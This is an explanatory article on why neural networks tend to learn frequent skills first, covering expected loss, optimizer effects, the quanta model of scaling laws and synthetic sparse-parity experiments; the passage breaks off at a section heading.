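# How the frequency of skills and features orders what neural networks learn

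## Expected loss and why frequency matters to it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the function's errors on a large set of examples. The quantity that training reduces is nearly always an average over the examples, so common situations count for more than rare ones. Researchers have inferred from this that networks learn frequent things first and rarer things later, and that a network of a given size may never learn the rarest. This account matters most for unusual conditions, which contribute little to the average.

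### The average and its parts

The loss is a number that measures the error on one example. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and 5 nats if it gave that token a probability of about 0.7%. Training lowers the mean loss over all tokens. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, write the standard objective as a weighted mean in which every token has weight 1.

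The expected loss is the mean over the whole training distribution, in which each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency. Sort the inputs into kinds so that each input belongs to exactly one. If $p_k$ is the fraction of inputs of kind $k$, and $l_k$ is the average loss on them, then

$$L=\sum_k p_k\,l_k .$$

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any network and any way of sorting. Now suppose that some skill lowers the loss on kind $k$ from $b_k$ to $a_k$ and changes nothing elsewhere. Learning it lowers the expected loss by

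$$\Delta L = p_k\,(b_k-a_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the skill's use frequency, $b_k-a_k$ is the loss it saves on each use, and the product is its utility.

If a condition appears in one input in a million and adds 5 nats to the loss of a network that hasn't learned to handle it, it raises the average loss by 0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 nats. Learning to handle it therefore has far less utility than a skill that reduces the loss by 0.01 nats on one input in ten. That reduction is too small to notice on any single input, equivalent to raising the right token's probability from 50% to 50.5%. Yet the common skill's utility is 0.001 nats, 200 times that of the rare skill, even though the rare skill reduces the loss by 500 times as much on each use. The rare condition would have to appear in one input in 5,000 for the two skills to have equal utility.

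The sum over kinds of input is exact, but a sum over skills needs an assumption. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat skills as indivisible units called quanta. They derive their sum over skills for inputs that each rely on at most one skill. In real language models, they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to one prediction. In that case, the utility of a skill depends on which others the network already has, and the formula for $\Delta L$ is a first approximation.

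### From the loss to the gradient

Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering a loss. The gradient records how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters a little way against it. Because the expected loss is a weighted sum, so is its gradient:

$$\nabla L=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla l_k .$$

A condition that occurs once in a million inputs therefore supplies its own gradient multiplied by a millionth.

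*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a deliberately crude model of how class frequency affects gradient descent. Each class of input has its own parameter $w_k$, whose correct value is zero, and its own loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$. With step size $\alpha$, gradient descent multiplies $w_k$ by $(1-\alpha p_k)$ at every step, where $p_k$ is the class's share of the data. If the most common class makes up a tenth of the data, a step size of 10 removes its error in a single step. At the same step size, the error on a one-in-a-million class shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Much larger steps would speed up learning on the rare class but make training unstable on the common one.

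The weights $p_k$ stay fixed during training, but the gradients they multiply change. Once the network has learned the common classes, their gradients shrink, and the rare classes contribute a growing share of the total. The optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) matters too. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. In the crude model, this nearly cancels the factor $p_k$. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model, plain stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time) made little or no progress on infrequent words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They reproduced the gap with images by adding about 10,000 new classes of five pictures each to the ten classes of a standard set of handwritten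 digits. Gradient descent stalled on the rare half of the data. But when examples are close to orthogonal, so that learning one barely affects the others, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast despite the imbalance.

Adam-type methods also introduce their own error, which Kar (2026) analyses in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* using RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. The running estimate of gradient size is largest just after a rare token appears, which damps the upward correction. During the long gap that follows, the estimate decays and the many small downward corrections grow relatively stronger, so the predicted probability settles below the true frequency. Kar's formula gives a token that occurs about once in 800,000 a predicted probability of roughly 3% of its true frequency, with a common setting and batches of 4,096 tokens. The formula assumes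 evenly spaced arrivals, and random arrivals made the bias worse. Larger batches reduce the bias, and plain gradient descent does not have it in the same model. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the size of an update across its independent directions, learned rare classes better than Adam. The optimizer can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of frequency on learning speed, but it does not change a skill's utility.

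### Frequency, utility and importance

If the network already predicts a pattern well, the pattern's utility is close to zero however often it occurs, because there is little loss left to remove. Frequency and utility also differ for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is known as superposition. In the regression model in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount of the task's variance that the feature explains. The dominant feature of a rare task can therefore have a higher utility than a minor feature of a common task.

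The expected loss has no term for how much a prediction matters to people. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, acknowledges that the model's training objective "weights every token equally and lacks a notion of what is most important to ...". Gwern Branwen gives an example in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Any reader would notice if a model picked "he" or "she" at random for a named woman, yet always getting it right would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) found that neither the frequency of an error nor the difficulty of correcting it determined how important people judged it to be. Errors with determiners (words such as "a" and "the") are extremely common, so correcting them raises a system's score a lot, but people do not much mind them. They do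 mind spelling errors, which are easy to correct.

Designers can change how much each error counts in the loss. In the same work, giving more weight in training to the errors that people care about made the network improve more on those errors, though not by a large margin. Li and colleagues give more weight to tokens that are frequent within a passage and rare elsewhere, which reduces verbatim memorization. Their scheme still uses word statistics as a stand-in for importance, so a rare but uninformative string can score highly. To weight conditions by importance, designers first have to know which ones matter.

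### Power laws and the long tail

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Zipf's law, the best-known case in language, is that the $k$-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. In an idealized vocabulary of 100,000 words, the most common word makes up about 8% of all text, and the least common appears once in 1.2 million words. Words outside the top hundred still make up 57% of the text. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) gives this combination of steep imbalance and a heavy tail as the reason gradient descent does badly on such data, and worse as the vocabulary grows.

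Each rare item adds very little to the expected loss, but together rare items can make up most of it. A network with a low average loss must have learned many of them, though it could have missed any particular one with almost no effect on that average.

The loss also follows power laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) summarizes neural scaling laws as the observation that the loss on unseen data falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, over many orders of magnitude. Many theorists connect this to the frequencies of skills. If those frequencies follow a power law and networks learn the frequent skills first, then the loss falls as a power law too. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same dependence for learning in general. The learning curve is exponential when all situations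 occur equally often, and a power law when their frequencies follow a power law.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, dispute the connection. They attribute the exponents to general properties of the networks and argue that the frequencies in the data mainly change the coefficients. In their account, the loss from incomplete training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of the softmax function that turns outputs into probabilities. Further terms fall in inverse proportion to the network's width, because of superposition, and to its depth. Their formula fits the published losses of several families of language models, although they present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Both accounts predict a smooth power law, so observing one is poor evidence that a network learned things in order of frequency.

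### Three different orderings

"Networks learn frequent things first" can be a claim about training steps, data or parameters. For training steps, the order is when each skill appears during a single network's training run. For data, it is how much data each skill requires, found by training separate networks on larger and larger data sets, each for as long as it helps. For parameters, it is how large a network must be before each skill appears, given ample data and training time. Michaud and colleagues derive all three orderings from the same list of use frequencies, but with a separate assumption for each. They assume that rare skills take more steps because their gradients are weak, that a skill needs some minimum number of examples in the data, and that a network has room for only so many skills.

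Training time, network size and the amount of data can each limit what a network learns, even when the other two don't. In the crude model of Kunstner and colleagues, every class has its own parameter, so classes don't compete for capacity. The model learns classes strictly in order of frequency, but the error on every class goes to zero if training continues, so network size doesn't determine which classes it can learn. In the regression model of Huang and colleagues, network size is the limit. A network of width $N$ does best by keeping the $N$ features of highest utility, and further training doesn't change which features those are. Data can be the limit when neither time nor size is. A one-in-a-million condition has a 90% chance of never occurring in a sample of 100,000 examples, and if it doesn't occur, even a larger network trained for longer can't learn it from that sample.

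Huang and colleagues therefore separate two reasons why a small network might lag behind a large one. They call what the small network would learn given unlimited data "learnable via data scaling", and what it would still fail to learn "learnable via model scaling". These cases can't be distinguished from a training run that stopped early, because a missing skill may be one the network would soon have learned or one it has no room for.

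Even within one run, the order depends on more than frequency. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tested a synthetic task at several levels of difficulty, and when the levels followed a power law in frequency, the easier ones still improved before the harder ones. Timing also affects learning. Huang and colleagues found that a task was learned less well when its examples came in widely spaced clusters than when they came steadily, even though its overall frequency, and so the expected loss, was the same.

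### Success on average and success on every input

A network succeeds on average if $L$ is low, and in the worst case if $l_k$ is low for every kind of input. Which standard applies depends on how the network is used. Brown and colleagues, discussing misuse of GPT-3, considered a text-producing bot that is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the rest. It would save labour, but a person would still have to check the output. Branwen uses human lives to show why rare failures can matter, since one bad decision among millions can end in prison or death.

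Branwen also argues, more optimistically, that once a model has learned the easy regularities, further reductions in loss must come increasingly from rare and difficult cases, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to handle those too. This is true in the limit, because a network with no avoidable loss has missed nothing that occurs in the data. But real networks retain some avoidable loss, and even 0.001 nats leaves room for 200 separate one-in-a-million conditions at 5 nats each. A low average does bound the loss under any one condition, but for very rare conditions the bound is too high to be useful.

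The frequencies can also change after training. If the one-in-a-million condition occurs one time in a thousand when people use the network, its contribution to the average loss rises from 0.000005 to 0.005 nats, even though the network hasn't changed.

A network may still handle a rare condition well by using skills it learned for common inputs. In that case $l_k$ is low even though its weight in training, $p_k$, was tiny. The average loss is nearly the same whether the network handles the condition well or badly. The question is then what, if anything, we can infer from a low average loss about how the network will handle a rare disturbance, meaning a condition that has low probability in training and calls for a particular response.

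## Theory: the quanta model and its frequency cutoff

Michaud and colleagues formalized the idea that networks learn frequent skills first. Their quanta model predicts a cutoff, the frequency of use below which a network with a given size, data set and training time has not learned a skill. It also predicts how much of the expected loss comes from skills below the cutoff. Its closest forerunner describes a learner that only memorizes and does not involve a neural network.

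### Hutter's memorizing learner

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model in which the error falls as a power of the number of examples. In this model, each example has one feature (here just a type of input) from an infinite list, and that feature alone determines the right answer. The learner stores each feature it sees with its answer, and it gets a new example right only if it has already stored that example's feature. It therefore learns a feature from a single example, and learning one feature never helps with another.

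If feature $k$ has frequency $p_k$, the chance that $D$ examples all miss it is $(1-p_k)^D$. The learner errs when the next example shows a feature that the first $D$ missed, so its expected error is

$$E_D=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p_k\,(1-p_k)^D .$$

A feature with frequency $10/D$ has only about a 1 in 20,000 probability of being absent from the table. This probability is 37% at a frequency of $1/D$ and approaches 100% for much rarer features. The table therefore has a gradual cutoff around a frequency of $1/D$. Two data sets of the same size will contain different features from near this cutoff, so which of them a given learner learns depends on chance.

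How fast the error falls depends on how the frequencies fall with rank. With $m$ equally common features, the error shrinks exponentially, roughly as $e^{-D/m}$. With power-law frequencies, $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, it shrinks as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Hutter also found that when frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error follows a power law with an exponent of 1, much steeper than most measured learning curves. Real text is close to the power-law case. In the first 20,469 words of one book, more than half of the distinct words appeared only once, and a power law fitted the learning curve for classifying the words reasonably well.

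Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" but believes it captures a true reason for the way error falls with data. The learner can't generalize, its table has no size limit, and it needs no training time. The quanta model adds limits on size and training time.

### Three hypotheses and the loss they imply

Michaud and colleagues state their quantization hypothesis in three parts:

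1. Many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, which are pieces of knowledge or skills that a network has either learned or not learned. Which quanta it has learned determines its performance.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. Optimally trained networks learn them in order of usefulness, so scale only changes how far down the list a network gets.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

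To derive the loss, number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used and let the use frequency of quantum $k$ be

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},\qquad \zeta(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k^{-s},$$

with $\alpha>0$. Dividing by the zeta function $\zeta$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that each input relies on exactly one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its inputs from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the expected loss

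$$L_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}a\,p_k+\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}b\,p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k .$$

The last sum is the share of inputs that rest on unlearned quanta. An integral approximates it well when $n$ is large:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k\approx\frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} .$$

The excess loss, $L_n-a$, is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The curve is smooth even though each quantum is learned all at once, because each one changes the average loss so little.

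The derivation ranks quanta by frequency, while the second hypothesis ranks them by usefulness. The rankings agree here because every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, $b-a$, on each use. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the overall frequency of the token it should predict, so that its loss is $-\log p_k$. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use, by about 13.8 nats for a frequency of one in a million compared with 4.6 nats for one in a hundred. The ten-thousandfold difference in frequency far outweighs this threefold difference, and the excess loss only gains a factor that grows with $\log n$.

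### Cutoffs for data, steps and parameters

So far $n$ is just a number of quanta. Each kind of scale needs its own assumption to determine it.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum if at least $\tau$ training examples use it. A set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ uses of quantum $k$, so the cutoff frequency is $\tau/D$. Hutter's learner corresponds roughly to $\tau=1$. A larger $\tau$ makes the cutoff sharper, because large counts vary proportionally less than small ones. Repeating the same examples does not move the cutoff. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) states this explicitly in its own derivation, where repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

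The number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is assumed to be inversely proportional to its use frequency. If the most common quantum, with frequency $p_1$, takes $T$ steps, quantum $k$ takes $Tk^{\alpha+1}$ steps. After $S$ steps, the frequency cutoff is $Tp_1/S$.

In the quanta model, each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters has room for $n=N/C$ quanta, and the cutoff is the frequency of the last one that fits, $(N/C)^{-(\alpha+1)}/\zeta(\alpha+1)$.

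| What limits learning | Assumption | Frequency cutoff | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples, $D$ | Each quantum needs $\tau$ examples | $\tau/D$ | $\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ |
| Number of steps, $S$ | Learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$ | $\propto 1/S$ | $\propto S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ |
| Number of parameters, $N$ | Each quantum takes $C$ parameters | $\propto N^{-(\alpha+1)}$ | $\propto N^{-\alpha}$ |

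For a cutoff $f$, the excess loss is proportional to $f^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, whether parameters, data or training steps set the cutoff. The loss scales with a different exponent in parameters than in data or steps because extra parameters add quanta directly, while extra data or steps only lower the minimum frequency at which a quantum can be learned. If $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta and lowers the cutoff by a factor of 2.8. Doubling the data halves the cutoff, which adds only 59% more quanta.

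When several limits apply at once, the highest frequency cutoff determines which quanta the network learns. Suppose a disturbance occurs in one input in a million and $\tau$ is 100. The network needs 100 million examples to learn the response, and it also needs room for every more frequent quantum. That is about 5,300 quanta if $\alpha=0.5$ and about 33,000 if $\alpha=0.083$. A network with room for only 5,000 quanta would not learn the response, however much data it had.

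In practice, the parameter and data limits are less separate. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, which their model leaves out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* therefore proposes a joint law in which the number of quanta depends on both parameters and unique data, with a smooth transition between the two limits.

### Why the unlearned tail is large

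Take $\alpha=0.5$ and a network that has learned 10,000 quanta. The zeta function is about 2.61 at 1.5, so the last quantum has a use frequency of $10^{-6}/2.61$, or about 4 in 10 million. The unlearned quanta together matter on $0.01/(0.5\times2.61)$ of inputs, or about 0.8%. That is 20,000 times the frequency of the last quantum learned. In general,

$$\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{n}{\alpha}\,p_n .$$

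Each unlearned quantum has a frequency below $p_n$, but the frequencies fall so slowly with rank that those of the unlearned quanta add up to $n/\alpha$ times $p_n$. This multiple grows with the number of learned quanta, $n$.

The effect is much stronger if $\alpha$ is 0.083, the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia family of language models. The rarest quantum learned by a network with a million quanta would then be used on 2.5 in 100 million inputs, yet about 30% of inputs would still depend on quanta the network hasn't learned. Halving that share would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, compared with 4 times as many if $\alpha=0.5$. In tests on random inputs, the network would often need a quantum it hasn't learned, but almost never the same one twice.

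Predictions on these inputs need not be badly wrong, since their loss is only $b$ instead of $a$. The 30% also depends on the power law continuing far beyond what researchers can check. Half of it comes from quanta more than 8,000 times rarer than the last one learned, with use frequencies below 3 in a trillion. Real lists of skills may end sooner. Hutter points out that with a finite vocabulary, the error eventually falls exponentially because hardly any unseen words are left.

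### Testing the assumptions

Michaud and colleagues think discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Language models usually improve gradually with scale, and a smooth process might explain this more simply than a large number of hidden jumps. Without discreteness, networks would still learn skills in order, but the cutoff would be gradual, and they would partly learn the skills below it.

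If inputs need more than one quantum each, the tail affects more of them. For example, if an input needs ten quanta, each drawn independently from the distribution with $\alpha=0.5$, the chance that at least one is missing is about 7%, compared with the 0.8% above for a single quantum. The expected loss can still be a sum over quanta if each one lowers the loss by a fixed amount, regardless of which others are present.

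The assumption that skills are independent is harder to defend. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization hypothesis treats skills as separate contributions and leaves their dependencies largely unexplored. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of quanta might be more realistic. Dependencies can delay a rare skill, because the network must learn its prerequisites first, but they can also make it easier to learn if it consists mostly of common parts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's flat list with data generated by nested rules. In a classification task where all the rules are equally common, a network learns all of them once the data set passes a certain size, and that size still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

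The quanta model also leaves out forgetting. Each quantum switches from unlearned to learned and stays learned, whereas in Novikov's general theory forgetting helps determine the shape of the learning curve. This omission could matter most for rare skills, which have the longest gaps between uses.

If every quantum takes the same number of parameters and the same number of examples, the data exponent must be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the parameter exponent. Measured exponents can test this assumption. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to settle the matter. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, cites two estimates from the Chinchilla experiments on language models. The original fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which is close to the predicted data exponent of 0.25. A later reanalysis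 gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, so the predicted data exponent of 0.26 is clearly too low.

The mismatch can disappear if some quanta need more parameters or examples than others. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let the number of parameters for quantum $k$ grow as $k^{\delta}$ and the number of examples as $k^{\varepsilon}$. The scaling exponents become $\alpha/(1+\delta)$ for parameters and $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\varepsilon)$ for data. With $\alpha=0.59$, $\delta=0.68$ and $\varepsilon=0$, these match the reanalysis. The parameter cutoff then falls as about $N^{-0.95}$, instead of the $N^{-1.35}$ implied when every quantum needs the same number of parameters, so a model must grow more to learn equally rare skills. But the two extra adjustable exponents make the theory harder to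 refute.

The number of parameters a quantum needs may also depend on the architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quanta model to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more tasks with the same number of parameters and tokens. If some quanta need more parameters than others, a network too small to learn them all would do best to prioritize them by utility per parameter rather than by frequency. A rare skill that needs few parameters could then rank ahead of a common one that needs many.

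### Common skills that keep absorbing capacity

In the quanta model, a network uses only $C$ parameters for a common skill, then learns other skills. Brill drops this assumption. In Brill's model, the data form clusters, each with its own target function, which a network can fit more or less closely. Brill derives the cluster sizes from percolation theory, the mathematics of randomly connected sites. At the threshold where a giant cluster is about to form, the sizes follow a power law with $\alpha=1$ for high-dimensional data. Well above the threshold, one giant cluster dominates, and there is no sequence of quanta to learn.

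Suppose that the network has $N$ units of capacity and spends $n_k$ of them on cluster $k$. The cluster then contributes

$$L_k=k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,n_k^{-r}$$

to the loss if $n_k\ge1$, and $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ if it gets no capacity. The number $r$ describes how quickly extra capacity improves the fit. It depends on the type of network and on the dimension of the clusters.

To minimize the total, the last unit of capacity must save equally much wherever the network spends it. One more unit on cluster $k$ saves about $r\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}n_k^{-(r+1)}$. Making this equal across clusters gives

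$$n_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)/(r+1)}$$

up to a certain rank, beyond which clusters get nothing. The first units all go to the largest cluster. Once the network fits that cluster fairly well, the second largest becomes the better investment, but the largest keeps drawing capacity as the network grows.

For networks of ReLU units (a standard type), Brill estimates that $r=1$. With $\alpha=1$ and 10,000 units of capacity, the largest cluster takes about 1,400 units, and only about the top 1,400 clusters get any capacity. A quanta model with one unit per quantum would cover 10,000 quanta. Since frequency here falls as the square of rank, the frequency cutoff is about 50 times higher in Brill's model. If $r=0.5$, the largest cluster takes 38% of the capacity, and fewer than 500 clusters get any.

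The quanta model holds when $r$ is much larger than $\alpha$. The network then fits each cluster well with little capacity, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. When $r$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, the loss falls as $N^{-r}$ for large $N$. The exponent then reflects how fast the network refines its common skills, and we can't infer the frequencies of the rare ones from it. A larger network could follow a perfect power law mostly by improving its common skills.

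Unlike capacity, data can't shift from rare clusters to common ones in this model, because random sampling fixes the number of examples from each cluster. The data cutoff remains at about $1/D$, as in Hutter's model.

Brill's result describes the best allocation, assuming unlimited data, perfect optimization and equally complex functions. Brill tested it with a form of nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, where the best of 2,000 random allocations of 500 units was close to the predicted one. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that neural networks allocate capacity this way.

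Like the quanta model, Brill's theory also faces the difficulty of converting capacity into parameters. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, the theory allows a parameter exponent of 1. If capacity is instead proportional to the network's width, the exponent for the Chinchilla models would be 0.387, close to the measured values. The cutoff would then fall only as the 0.77 power of the number of parameters, rather than as the square.

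### Deriving the order from gradient descent

Michaud and colleagues assume the order in which networks learn quanta. Their second hypothesis concerns "optimally trained" networks. An optimal network with limited capacity keeps the most useful quanta by definition, but gradient descent might not produce such a network. They argue that rare quanta take more training steps because their gradients are weaker, but the proportionality to $1/p_k$ is a guess. In their synthetic experiments, the number of steps grew more slowly, roughly as $p_k^{-0.81}$, so a task 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long.

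Minniti and colleagues give an approximate derivation. Let $p_q$ be the share of inputs that need a missing quantum $q$, and consider the direction in parameter space that would build it. On those inputs, the loss falls along that direction with an average slope $s_q$. Other inputs are assumed to push neither way on average. Each step of size $\eta$ then moves the parameters about $\eta p_q s_q$ in the right direction. If they have to travel a distance $d_q$, the time needed is

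$$T_q\approx\frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q}=\frac{\kappa_q}{\eta\,p_q},\qquad \kappa_q=\frac{d_q}{s_q}.$$

This supports the $1/p_k$ rule when all quanta are equally difficult. But the difficulty $\kappa_q$ depends on what the network has already learned. Computing $x^8$ directly is hard, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number and apply that skill three times. A quantum ten times rarer than another will come first if it is more than ten times easier at that moment.

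To check this order, Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) to write numerals as English words. The units of behaviour that appeared later did tend to be less frequent, and the ratio of frequency to difficulty fell, though their measure of difficulty was crude. The same task also shows how a network can lack a skill because it has too little data. The training set had only 300 numbers, with little evidence on how to handle internal zeros, as in 3002. A ten-layer transformer got 62% of such numbers right. An identical one got 89% right when training also steered its layers towards the intermediate steps of a program that solves the task, so the first network was large enough to learn the skill but hadn't learned it from the examples.

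Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, obtain the order in time exactly, for a model much simpler than a neural network. The model already contains a function $g_k$ that performs each skill, and training only has to turn it on. Its output is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}u_k v_k\,g_k ,$$

where the product $u_kv_k$ must grow from a small starting value $r_0$ to 1. Using a product of two parameters imitates the layers of a network. While both are small, each slows the growth of the other, and as they grow they speed each other up. In the limit of very small steps, the strength of skill $k$ at time $t$ is

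$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{r_0}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k t}} .$$

Frequency appears only in the product $p_kt$, so every skill follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched in time by $1/p_k$. If all skills have equal starting values, the model learns them strictly in order of frequency. After calibration on a single skill, the model predicted fairly well when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills in a synthetic task.

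To model the effect of data, Nam and colleagues assume that each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn fully, and calculate how much of it is learned from fewer. With half the required number, the model learns the skill to 29% of its full strength. Real networks learned less from a few examples than the model does. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network may treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more frequent skills, which would put the rare skill at a further disadvantage.

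The quanta model assumes that networks gain skills in order of frequency as they get larger, so a model of size $N$ contains the $N$ most frequent skills. Small real networks mostly followed this order, but in some runs they used their units for a less frequent skill and missed a more frequent one, perhaps because of their starting values.

The model also implies the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training time. Training should last just long enough to learn the rarest skill the network has room for, which makes the cutoffs for steps and parameters equal. The number of steps must then grow as $N^{\alpha+1}$, so computation grows as $N^{\alpha+2}$ and the cutoff falls as computation to the power $-(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, ten times the computation lowers the cutoff by a factor of about four.

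In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove which skills a network learns first as training time or network size grows, without building in the skills. A two-layer network learns a target that is a sum of many functions, each depending on one direction in the input space and having its own strength. The network starts with small random parameters and gets a new random example at every step. It makes almost no progress on a given direction for a long time, and then one of its units suddenly aligns with it. That direction then stops contributing to the error, so the other units can learn the rest. The network learns stronger directions first, although the order also depends on how closely some unit happens to align with each direction at the start. A network of width $m$ learns roughly the $m$ strongest directions, up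 to logarithmic factors.

Strength takes the place of frequency in this proof because every direction affects the answer on every input. Learning a direction of strength $a_p$ lowers the mean squared error in proportion to $a_p^2$, and this reduction corresponds to utility in the quanta model. If the reductions fall with rank as $p^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss falls with width as $m^{-\alpha}$, as it does with parameters in the quanta model. The exponent for training time is twice the quanta model's when the step size is fixed, but equals the quanta model's $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ when the step size suits the number of examples.

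The result holds for orthogonal directions in a space with far more dimensions than directions to learn. The proof doesn't cover a rare disturbance that calls for a large response, even though it could have the same utility as a weak direction that matters on every input. Every example in the proof carries some information about every direction, whereas most training steps would contain no example of the disturbance.

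## Synthetic tasks: the order of learning within a training run

Nobody has a complete list of the skills that ordinary text requires or knows how often each is needed. Researchers have therefore built synthetic tasks in which they choose the skills, set the frequency of each, and record when a network learns it. They can make the same skill common in one run and rare in another to test whether frequency itself causes the order of learning. In these experiments, networks usually learn the common skills first. The time they take to learn the rare ones depends heavily on the optimizer and on what they have already learned.

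### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity task, the answer is the parity of a few of the input bits, and the network has to learn which ones from examples. Michaud and colleagues combined many such tasks into one, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, to mark the subtask. The task bits follow, and each subtask uses a fixed subset of them.

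With three subtasks and six task bits, one possible input is 010 110100. The second control bit is 1, so the input belongs to subtask 2. If subtask 2 uses task bits 2, 3 and 6, which are 1, 0 and 0, the answer is 1. With the control bits 100, the same task bits would belong to subtask 1. If subtask 1 uses task bits 1, 4 and 5, which are 1, 1 and 0, the answer is 0.

A network that has found only two of the three relevant bits can't do better than guess, because the answer also depends on the third, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Since a partial solution doesn't improve accuracy, each subtask behaves much like a quantum.

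Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each with three relevant bits out of 100. They set $\alpha=0.4$, so a subtask's frequency fell as its rank to the power $-1.4$. The most common subtask made up about 35% of inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 200,000 steps, using Adam and fresh batches of 20,000 examples, so even the rarest subtask appeared about once per batch.

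The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Learning time grows as about $p_k^{-0.81}$, where $p_k$ is the subtask's frequency, so the rarest subtask takes about 1,150 times as long to learn as the most common one, although it is 6,000 times rarer.

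They also varied the amount of data, from 10,000 to 5 million examples, and the width of the hidden layer, from 10 to 500 units. Each subtask had a rough threshold of data or width below which networks failed to learn it, and more frequent subtasks generally had lower thresholds. The order was noisier for width. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns. Their data experiments used one network size and one random seed, which removed that source of noise.

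When they trained repeatedly on a fixed data set, they measured the loss at the point where the mean loss on unseen data was lowest, a common stopping point. Networks that trained past this point learned more subtasks. The total number learned, including these later subtasks, grew with the amount of data roughly as the quanta model predicts. A stopping rule based on average loss can therefore end training while the network is still learning rare skills.

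Nam and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam for most of their parity experiments. They calibrated their solvable model by slowing all its learning 22-fold, to account for the time a network takes to find the relevant bits. With that single change, the model's inverse law fitted all five subtasks fairly well, which suggests that the law describes plain gradient descent better than it describes Adam.

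### Why a task ten times rarer can take only twice as long

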